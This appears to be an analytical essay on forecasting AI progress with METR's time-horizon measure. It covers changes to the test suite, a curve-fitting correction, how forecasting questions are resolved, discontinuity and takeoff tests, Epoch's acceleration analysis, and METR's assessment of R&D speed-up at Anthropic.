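The 30-minute crossing is harder to date, because METR's January comparison has no TH1.1 value for either of the models that were close to 30 minutes on TH1.0. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 29 minutes, would reach the threshold if its estimate rose by about 4%, while o1, at 39 minutes, would drop below it only if its estimate fell by more than 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was clearly past the threshold, so its release is the latest possible date for the crossing.

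| First model to reach 30 minutes | Gap if o3 is first to reach 2 hours | Gap if GPT-5 is first to reach 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024 | 176 days | 289 days |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | 132 days | 245 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 51 days | 164 days |

The natural guess for TH1.1 is 132 days, since o1 could lose almost a quarter of its time horizon and still count. Pfau's ruling used 289 days. His answer would be YES in every cell of the table, but the different gaps imply very different rates of AI improvement. Two doublings in 289 days is one every 145 days, while two in 132 days is one every 66 days, which is faster than any trend METR has fitted.

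The change of suite shortened the fitted doubling time for models since 2023 by only about a fifth, but with o1 as the lower crossing, it shortened this gap by nearly half, from 245 days to 132. The gap shrank this much because o3's estimate rose by 27 minutes and happened to end up one minute above the threshold.

### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve fitting contained a penalty on steep curves. According to Barry's note for METR, the program chose each curve's height a and steepness b to maximise

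C × (fit to the data) − b²

with C set to 10. The fit here is the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the results METR observed. Adding a penalty of this kind is called *regularisation*, and statisticians often use it to stop a curve from following the noise in a small dataset. In this case it was a mistake. METR kept the term in its code for convenience but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

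The penalty made every curve somewhat too shallow. The effect on the time horizon depended on how strong the model was. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so most of the data are on tasks shorter than its time horizon. The curve has to match the high success rates on those tasks, and if it then falls too slowly, it reaches 50% at too long a task length.

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, and this is the only well-measured point. The curve then reaches 50% at about 16 hours if b = 0.7 and at about 20 hours if b = 0.6.

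For a weak model, the error is in the opposite direction. If a model succeeds on only 20% of 4-minute tasks, its time horizon is about 60 seconds with a slope of b = 0.7 and about 48 seconds with b = 0.6. A model of intermediate ability has many tasks both shorter and longer than its time horizon, so its estimated 50% point changes little even if the slope is wrong.

Removing the penalty therefore cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, a fall of 17%, which equals 36 days of progress if time horizons double every 131 days. For a question with a 12-hour threshold, the first figure, which METR published on 20 February, would have counted as a crossing. The revised figure, published less than two weeks later, was one minute below the threshold.

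The correction tends to lengthen gaps because it delays the upper crossing more than the lower one. A 20% cut at the upper threshold delays that crossing by about a third of a doubling, or 42 days. The correction partly offsets the January change, which shortened gaps.

o3 had only one minute to spare, so a reduction of 1% is enough to bring it below 2 hours. The correction should have affected o3 less than the newest models, but a change of 1% is so small that the January figure can't settle the matter. GPT-5 would still be at 171 minutes after a full 20% cut. If o3 did fall short, the right-hand column of the table applies, and the gap is back to what it was on TH1.0.

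METR could reasonably make further changes of this kind. Barry's figures imply that using one slope for all models would put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Keeping the current method but correcting for noise in the human times would give 7 hours 38 minutes, just under the 8-hour working day. He is very unsure about the noise correction, but it could change the answer to a question that depends on whether Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours.

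### How mixing versions creates a false jump

Suppose that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles exactly every four months, and that a question is about the time between the 4-hour and 16-hour thresholds. On the old version of the test, AI reaches 4 hours on 1 January and 16 hours on 1 September. The gap is the eight months expected from two doublings.

The evaluator then releases a new version, on which every model's time horizon is 50% longer. A 50% increase is 0.58 doublings, so each threshold is crossed about 2.3 months earlier. On the new version, AI reached 4 hours in late October and 16 hours in late June, so the gap is still eight months.

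A forecaster who wrote down 1 January as the lower crossing and later reads the upper one off the new version gets a gap of only 5.7 months. That implies a doubling time of 2.8 months instead of four, although nothing has sped up. If the new version gives k times the old values, then

mixed gap = true gap − doubling time × log₂(k)

When k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the mixed gap is too long, which looks like a slowdown.

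METR's real figures can produce an even more extreme result. The table below uses thresholds of 1 and 2 hours and the values METR gave in January 2026. It treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose value is rounded to 60 minutes, as having reached the 1-hour threshold.

| Version used for the 1-hour crossing | 2-hour crossing on TH1.0 (GPT-5) | 2-hour crossing on TH1.1 (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 (o3) | 113 days | 0 days |
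| TH1.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 164 days | 51 days |

A forecaster could easily get a gap of zero by accident. In the spring of 2025, METR's chart showed o3 as the first model past 1 hour. If the forecaster noted that date, then checked the chart again in February 2026 for the first model past 2 hours, they would have found o3 again and might have concluded that AI had passed both thresholds in a single release.

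Using one version throughout removes the false jump, but the gap still depends on which version is used. It is 113 days on TH1.0 and 51 days on TH1.1, because the estimates for models around 1 hour and models around 2 hours changed by different percentages.

METR's long-run trend also mixes versions. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger suite, so it combined their TH1.0 values with TH1.1 values for later models and called the result a "stitched" trend. GPT-4's value fell by 35% under TH1.1 while GPT-3.5 kept its TH1.0 value, so the step between them looks more than half a doubling smaller than it does on TH1.0. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, with a slightly worse fit. A break of that size has little effect on a six-year trend, but it would distort a gap of a few months.

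### The new suite of November 2026

The update by Kinniment and colleagues raises the same problem at longer task lengths. According to Newsroom America, the new suite (TH2) includes much longer tasks as well as some that call for judgement, and the judgement tasks do not fit easily on a scale of human time.

The headline figures come from press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is between the TH1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the overall pace doesn't appear to have changed much with the new suite.

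Combining this result with the older ones gives a gap of about seven months between a working day and a working week, though the comparison may be unreliable if the measuring methods differ. On TH1.1, AI passed 8 hours in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Going from 8 to 40 hours takes 2.3 doublings, which should take a little over eight months at 3.6 months each. The observed gap is about a month and a half shorter, so on this comparison progress seems to have been faster than the trend.

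But the lower crossing comes from TH1.1 and the upper one from TH2. If TH2 gives values about a third higher than TH1.1 for the same model, the switch accounts for the whole difference. The phrase "about a working week" is also too vague for this purpose, since going from 35 to 45 hours takes 1.3 months at that pace. The press reports also don't establish that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the upper threshold. A forecaster would need TH2 values for the leading models of early 2026 to know whether the gap was really short.

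It is also hard to know how long the new tasks take people. If the errors Barry found in METR's human times are the same for much longer tasks, a task that a researcher guesses takes 40 hours would have an 80% range of about 10 to 150 hours for its true length. If four people finished the task and their geometric mean was 40 hours, the range would be 24 to 66 hours.

Independent errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but an error that all the long tasks share does not. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical spread between one person and another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A new suite that relied on a faster or slower group of people could therefore shift all the crossing dates by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling.

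ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though he couldn't test this. They would finish sooner than a typical professional, so the human times for the hardest tasks would be too short. This would affect the upper threshold more than the lower one and make AI's progress look slower than it was. A suite with much longer tasks could make this bias worse if only exceptional people can finish them.

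### Four ways to handle a new version

A question can *freeze* the version, so that only results from the original count. This keeps the two thresholds on the same scale, and forecasters know from the start what they are predicting. This approach works only if the evaluator keeps running the old version on new models and the old tasks remain hard enough.

Neither held for TH1.0. METR's web page gives TH1.0 values only for models released up to November 2025, and the highest is Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, so a question that used only TH1.0 and had an upper threshold of 8 hours could never have been settled. Other people can't take over the testing either, because METR keeps most of its tasks private. Only 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are public.

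A frozen question also has to specify more than the name of the suite. METR kept the name TH1.1 after the March correction, so the published estimate for "Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1" has been both 14.5 and 12 hours. The safest wording specifies the tasks, the curve-fitting method and the date of the published table. Since METR publishes its analysis code and its data on individual attempts, anyone can repeat the old calculation even if METR no longer uses it.

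The evaluator can also *rescore* the older models on the new version, so that both crossings are measured on the same version. This is easy for a correction like the one in March, because the evaluator only has to run new code on stored results. For a new suite, the evaluator has to test the old models again, and some of them may no longer be available.

In January, METR rescored 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 values. It left out the others because companies no longer offered them, they would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or they were well behind the best model when they came out. It ran the original GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew them, but only with the old test software.

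Leaving out the weaker models makes sense for a trend line, but it can hide which model crossed a threshold first. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a time horizon of 109 minutes on TH1.0, and METR's January comparison has no TH1.1 value for it. An increase of just over 10% would have taken it past 2 hours, and the switch to TH1.1 raised o3 by 29% and GPT-5 by 55%. If the March correction brought o3 below 2 hours, Grok 4 may have passed that threshold first, rather than GPT-5.

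If nobody has rescored the models near the lower threshold, a forecaster can try *linking*, which means estimating how values on one version convert to values on the other. The simplest way is to compare models measured on both versions. For the five 2025 models in the January table, the TH1.1 value is on average (geometric mean) 1.23 times the TH1.0 value. The forecaster can then estimate TH1.1 values for the models from that period that METR didn't rescore by multiplying their TH1.0 values by 1.23.

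This assumes that the change of version affects all models of similar ability equally, which the table contradicts. The factor ranges from 1.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.55 for GPT-5, and a single model typically differs from the average by about a fifth of a doubling, or 28 days of progress. The two versions of GPT-4 were at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on TH1.0 but almost level on TH1.1.

Errors this large can change the date of a crossing. Applying a factor of 1.23 gives horizons of 115 minutes for o3 and 134 for Grok 4, which would place the 2-hour crossing in July 2025. The crossing falls in April under the January release of TH1.1 and in August under TH1.0. The factor also can't be used for much weaker models, since the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 decreased from TH1.0 to TH1.1.

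The other way of linking uses shared tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical framework to put results from many tests on one scale, and the same idea works for two versions of one suite. The framework is a form of the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data.

Suppose a model's log-odds of success on a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. Model P succeeds on half of a group of old tasks, so its ability equals their difficulty, say 5. It succeeds on 27% of a group of new, longer tasks, which is log-odds of −1, so the new tasks have a difficulty of 6. A later model, Q, solves all the old tasks and 73% of the new ones. Its log-odds on the new tasks are +1, so its ability is 7, two units above P's.

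P makes this link possible because it succeeds on some tasks of both kinds and fails on others. Q's results on the old tasks would have been useless on their own. As Ho and colleagues explain, a test can't show which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%. A link between TH1.1 and TH2 would therefore have to rely on models like those of early 2026, which still failed some of the old long tasks. Such a link also assumes that the shared tasks haven't become easier, for example because solutions leaked into a model's training data.

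The link gives only the difference in ability, which still has to be converted to hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe a time horizon as the result of three steps: estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, relate the difficulties to human time, and find the task length at which a model has even odds of success. Shared tasks help only with the first step. The new tasks have to show how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours, and the relationship may not follow the line that fits the shorter tasks.

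Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities instead of time horizons if that relationship is in doubt. The Epoch Capabilities Index, built on Ho and colleagues' method, doesn't use human time at all. A forecaster could avoid the conversion into hours by defining the two thresholds as levels of ability, but the answer would no longer show what length of task AI can do.

The last option is to declare the question void if the version changes. This requires no assumptions about how the versions compare, and it is fair to people who bet on a particular measure. But evaluators usually replace a test because models have become too good for it, so questions are most likely to be voided when progress is fast. The remaining questions would then make progress look slower than it was, and forecasters who expected rapid progress would get no credit for it. A strict rule would also void too many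 questions. METR's time horizon measure changed three times in 2026, so any question about it that was open throughout that year would have been voided.

The best default for a question about a gap is probably to date both crossings using the version in use when the question is settled, provided that METR has rescored every model that could plausibly have been the first to cross the lower threshold. The drawback is that the lower date can change after people have placed their bets. Linking the versions with a conversion factor is a reasonable fallback if every plausible factor gives the same answer. If the answer depends on the factor, voiding the question is more honest than choosing a factor after the result is in.

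### What question writers have done

Pfau's question had no provision for a new version of the suite. He settled it almost five months before TH1.1 came out, and the answer is the same on both suites. Later question writers have had more reason to plan for a change, and a 2026 market on METR's doubling time has a clause allowing for a successor to the current suite.

Such a clause is safer for a doubling time than for a crossing date, because a uniform change in time horizons moves only the crossing dates. But the doubling time can still change when the method does. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89 between TH1.0 and TH1.1, which would have changed the answer to a question about whether it would be below 100 days from no to yes.

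Another market, on whether the doubling time would be over 6 months, ended in dispute. METR's published figures leave room for disagreement because, on either suite, the doubling time is over 6 months for the trend since 2019 and under 6 months for the trend since 2023. The estimate for the trend since 2023 is less certain to be under 6 months on TH1.0, where the 95% interval extends to 211 days, than on TH1.1, where it extends only to 161. A clause about successor suites would not have helped without a rule on which models to include in the fit.

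METR's staff expected this kind of problem. In an informal poll, they predicted what the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026 if METR was still reporting a measure analogous to its current one. They gave the question only about a 60% chance of resolving cleanly. By May 2026, the best model had reached the 16-hour limit of TH1.1, so any answer above 16 hours depends on whether TH2 counts as analogous.

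## How can a sudden jump be told from a faster trend?

Different histories can produce the same gap between crossing dates, even when both dates come from the same version of the measure. AI may have been improving quickly all along, or it may have switched from a slower pace to a faster one. Or it may have kept its old pace except for a *discontinuity*, a single advance much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed.

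The table shows invented time horizons for each case, in minutes. In every column AI reaches 30 minutes in month 0 and 2 hours in month 6.

| Month | Steady fast trend | Change of slope | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| −6 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 480 | 480 | 240 |
| 18 | 1,920 | 1,920 | 480 |

In the first column, the time horizon doubles every three months throughout. In the second, the doubling time is six months until month 0 and three months afterwards. In the third, it is always six months, but one release in month 6 adds an extra doubling.

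A forecaster can tell the steady trend from the other two by the record before the lower crossing. Telling a change of slope from a step is harder, because the two columns differ by only half a doubling in month 3, which ordinary scatter between models could hide. The forecaster usually has to wait for releases after the upper crossing. The distinction affects the next forecast, since going from 2 to 8 hours takes six months after a change of slope and a year after a step.

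### Years of progress gained at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies advance in steps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a step by how early it arrived:

discontinuity = (progress made ÷ earlier rate) − time elapsed

In the group's example, a technology has been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

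AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *moderate* if it is 10 to 100 years and *large* if it is at least 100. It calls one *robust* if the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, which is a matter of judgement. It found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends, and ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a message across the ocean by 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of even ten years. One was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was AlexNet, a program that greatly improved image recognition in 2012. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts are a loose upper limit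 on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

Some of its cases combine a step with a change of slope. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises. The same problem applies to AI, where forecasters disagree about whether the time horizon is growing exponentially or faster.

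AI Impacts leaves out the moment when a measure first rises above zero. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that any first success counts as infinitely many years of progress if there was no progress before it. Someone counting successes within a task-length band should also leave out the first success, since the first completion of a 40-hour task would otherwise count as an infinite jump.

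The group's cut-offs are far too high for time horizons. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress is almost 19 doublings. A model that far ahead of a predecessor with a 30-minute time horizon would have a time horizon of about 100 working years. The formula still works, but it gives answers in days or months.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Definitions of its speed usually need a start and an end. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures it from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. Using this definition requires dating when AI crosses each threshold.

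The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economist could apply the test using only a table of world output, without deciding when takeoff began or which system caused it.

Suppose that output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years and then by 100%. Output increases by a factor of 2.57 over the first four years, so this takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3% in each of those four years, output rises by only 13% before the year in which it doubles, and the takeoff is fast.

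A "slow" takeoff can still be very quick by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year as AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1% as much as people. Growth in AI output alone nearly doubled total output over those four years, and slight growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin with AI at an eighth of human output, and the takeoff would count as fast under the test.

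A similar test for time horizons could be whether the horizon doubled over eight months before it first doubled within two. But world output changes fairly smoothly because it combines the work of billions of people, while the best time horizon jumps each time a new model takes the lead. The intervals would have to be long enough to include several releases, or the result would mostly depend on when models were released.

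### Two candidate jumps in early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 56 days later. METR's original estimates were about 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 for Opus 4.6. The increase in doublings is

log₂(870/394) ≈ 1.14

At METR's figure of 131 days per doubling for models since 2023, that is about 150 days of progress. Only 56 days passed, so the discontinuity is 94 days.

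METR's March correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 719 minutes, about twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. This reduces the step to one doubling, or 75 days ahead of trend. The last row of the table uses Barry's estimate for Opus 4.6, which excludes METR's public tasks, and assumes that excluding them would have left GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours.

| Estimates for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Doublings | Progress at 131 days per doubling | Ahead of trend |
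|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 394 and 870 minutes | 1.14 | 150 days | 94 days |
| Corrected: about 6 and 12 hours | 1.0 | 131 days | 75 days |
| Without the public tasks: about 6 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes | 0.26 | 34 days | −22 days |

Even if removing those tasks also lowered GPT-5.2's time horizon by 10%, Opus 4.6's lead over it would be no larger than the trend predicts. The whole apparent jump could therefore come from a few tasks that happened to suit Opus 4.6.

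The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Assuming a log-normal distribution, that implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, or 122 days of progress, which is larger than the jump itself. Counting only Opus 4.6's error, there is a 27% chance that its true lead over GPT-5.2 was no more than the trend predicts. If the two models share enough error to halve that standard deviation, the chance is about 11%. Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but this is weak evidence of a discontinuity.

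A model's lead also depends on which trend it is compared with. With the corrected values, Opus 4.6 is 140 days ahead of the trend since 2019 but only 33 days ahead of the trend since 2024.

Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a stronger candidate for a sudden jump. It was near the limit of METR's suite, so its time horizon can't show whether it was one, but it scored well above the trend on other measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale using the item-response method described earlier. Unlike a time horizon, the index can rise in a straight line without conversion, so analysts compare points gained per year.

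Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. Its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a discontinuity of about five months.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump in ECI into time horizons and gets about 2.86 doublings in the two months after Opus 4.6. That would put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours, roughly ten months ahead of a trend that doubles every 131 days. The upper end of METR's own interval for an early version was 55 hours. The conversion assumes that an ECI point corresponds to as many doublings at the top of the scale as it did lower down, which METR's result gives some reason to doubt.

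### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

A sudden jump can show up in the results of individual models, but detecting a change in the trend's slope requires the whole series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves would have predicted later results on four measures.

The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1. The third was an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

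Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace is constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | The two groups can differ in level and pace |
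| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
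| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. These formulas use the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single line means a constant doubling time, and the other curves allow the doubling time to change.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured its errors on later models. For time horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. Epoch then added the remaining observations one at a time, refitting the curves after each. Its main score was the typical error on results from the six months after each cut-off (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

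Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so in one version of the data Epoch filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. A single unusual model can also decide which curve ranks first, so Epoch dropped observations in turn and counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single line since 2023. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across those three measures. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump in performance and a faster trend afterwards, improving about two to three times as fast as the other models.

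WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that companies haven't directed their recent reinforcement learning at problems that allow few attempts and no tools. The test might instead have missed a real change, because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the time reasoning models appeared, so Epoch can't attribute the change to reasoning alone. A forecaster couldn't have used this curve in mid-2024, because there were no public reasoning models to fit the second line to.

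Several of the steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The evidence against a constant pace is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Newer evidence that progress sped up again comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the source of the roughly twofold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used in its latest forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

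METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes most of the time since reasoning models appeared, so if METR is right, this is a second change of slope in addition to the one Epoch found. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

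Mythos Preview makes it hard to tell whether the slope changed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single step at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and weaker model, supports that reading because it was only about one point above the old line.

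METR could also see three newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, its successors should have improved at the old rate. Instead, adding them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a step explains much of the result. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without this gain progress is about 1.4 times the old pace. A rough calculation with Anthropic's earlier figures gives a similar answer. The old pace was 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26 points. Subtracting the 5.8-point step at Mythos leaves about 20 points, or 1.5 times the old pace.

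The disagreement changes the predicted length of the next gap by about seven weeks. At 131 days per doubling, a fourfold increase takes 262 days. If speeding up the index shortens doubling times in proportion, the same increase would take 138 days with a speed-up of 1.9 and 187 days with a speed-up of 1.4.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing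 what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster.

The estimates from public evidence also depend on how METR analyses it. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, although 80,000 Hours says almost all came out near 2. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

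METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Two points support the guess: METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the steeper slope seems to begin around the time Claude could write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also gives little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An individual's work can speed up far more than the company's progress, because the company still has to wait for training runs and other slow steps.

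The curve a forecaster should extend depends on what caused the gain. If most of it came from a bigger training run, progress should slow again until the next such run. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress may keep accelerating. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

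Anthropic had set a milestone at a doubled pace, two years of progress in one, and said in August that it had not reached it. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures behind that claim, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

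Unreleased models can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a company improves its models steadily for six months but releases only the last one, a chart based on release dates shows a flat stretch followed by a jump. A forecaster who sees a large jump after a long pause should check whether the company had unreleased intermediate models before concluding that progress was discontinuous.

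### Which pattern fits the gap of 2024 to 2025?

Pfau's gap, from the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, was 289 days. In that time, the time horizon on TH1.0 rose from 29 to 138 minutes, or 2.25 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, that rise would have taken 466 days, 177 more than it did. The table divides those 177 days among the four releases that set a new record.

| Model | Time horizon | Days since the previous record | Doublings | Gain on the trend |
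|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 minutes | 44 | 0.43 | 44 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 81 | 0.52 | 27 days |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 51 | 0.75 | 104 days |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 113 | 0.55 | 2 days |

o3 accounts for more than half of the gain, so it might look like a step. But its size depends heavily on the test set-up. METR's lower result with its new software, 78 minutes, would cut the gain to 48 days. On TH1.1, the gain is 148 days on that suite's long-run trend. Even that is within about one and a third standard deviations of no gain at all, if the two models' errors are independent.

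The pace before and after the gap is more informative. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the time horizon on TH1.0 doubled about every 267 days. During Pfau's gap it doubled every 128 days. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled every 102 days. Neither a steady fast trend nor a single step fits all three periods, because the pace was slow before the gap and fast after it.

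A faster trend fits best, perhaps with a modest jump as well. The gap began with a model that didn't use long reasoning and ended with one that did, and Epoch found both a faster trend and a jump at that transition. The doubling time also roughly halved, which agrees with Epoch's estimate that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

Forecasters had little chance of recognising this early. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already raised the possibility of a faster trend in 2024, but on the basis of only six data points. When Pfau settled his question in September 2025, the rapid progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 had not yet happened, and a temporary burst around o3 could reasonably have explained the short gap.

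## What does a short gap say about real work?

The best time horizon on METR's first suite rose more than fourfold in the 289 days between the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This would mean that AI could take over jobs four times as long as before only if models did about as well at real work as at METR's tests, and if a longer time horizon saved people proportionally more labour.

Kwa doubts the second of these in his January 2026 note for METR. He writes that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways. Suppose a programmer has to fix an AI's mistakes four times a week, for 30 minutes each time. If a better model needs help only twice a week but each fix takes an hour, the programmer saves no time.

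### What the test tasks leave out

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it, whereas a programmer's colleagues keep editing the same code.

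Kwa and colleagues also gave each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score based on 16 such factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The figure dates from March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, so it is a poor guide to current models. If the messier tasks were also longer, their length would explain part of the low success rate.

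METR also found that models perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program. Code can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to any maintainer.

A constant shortfall wouldn't change the gap, but Kwa gives a reason to expect the shortfall to grow. Any task that a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, and companies train their models extensively on such tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that is hard to score, which would make the gap shorter on the test than in the workplace.

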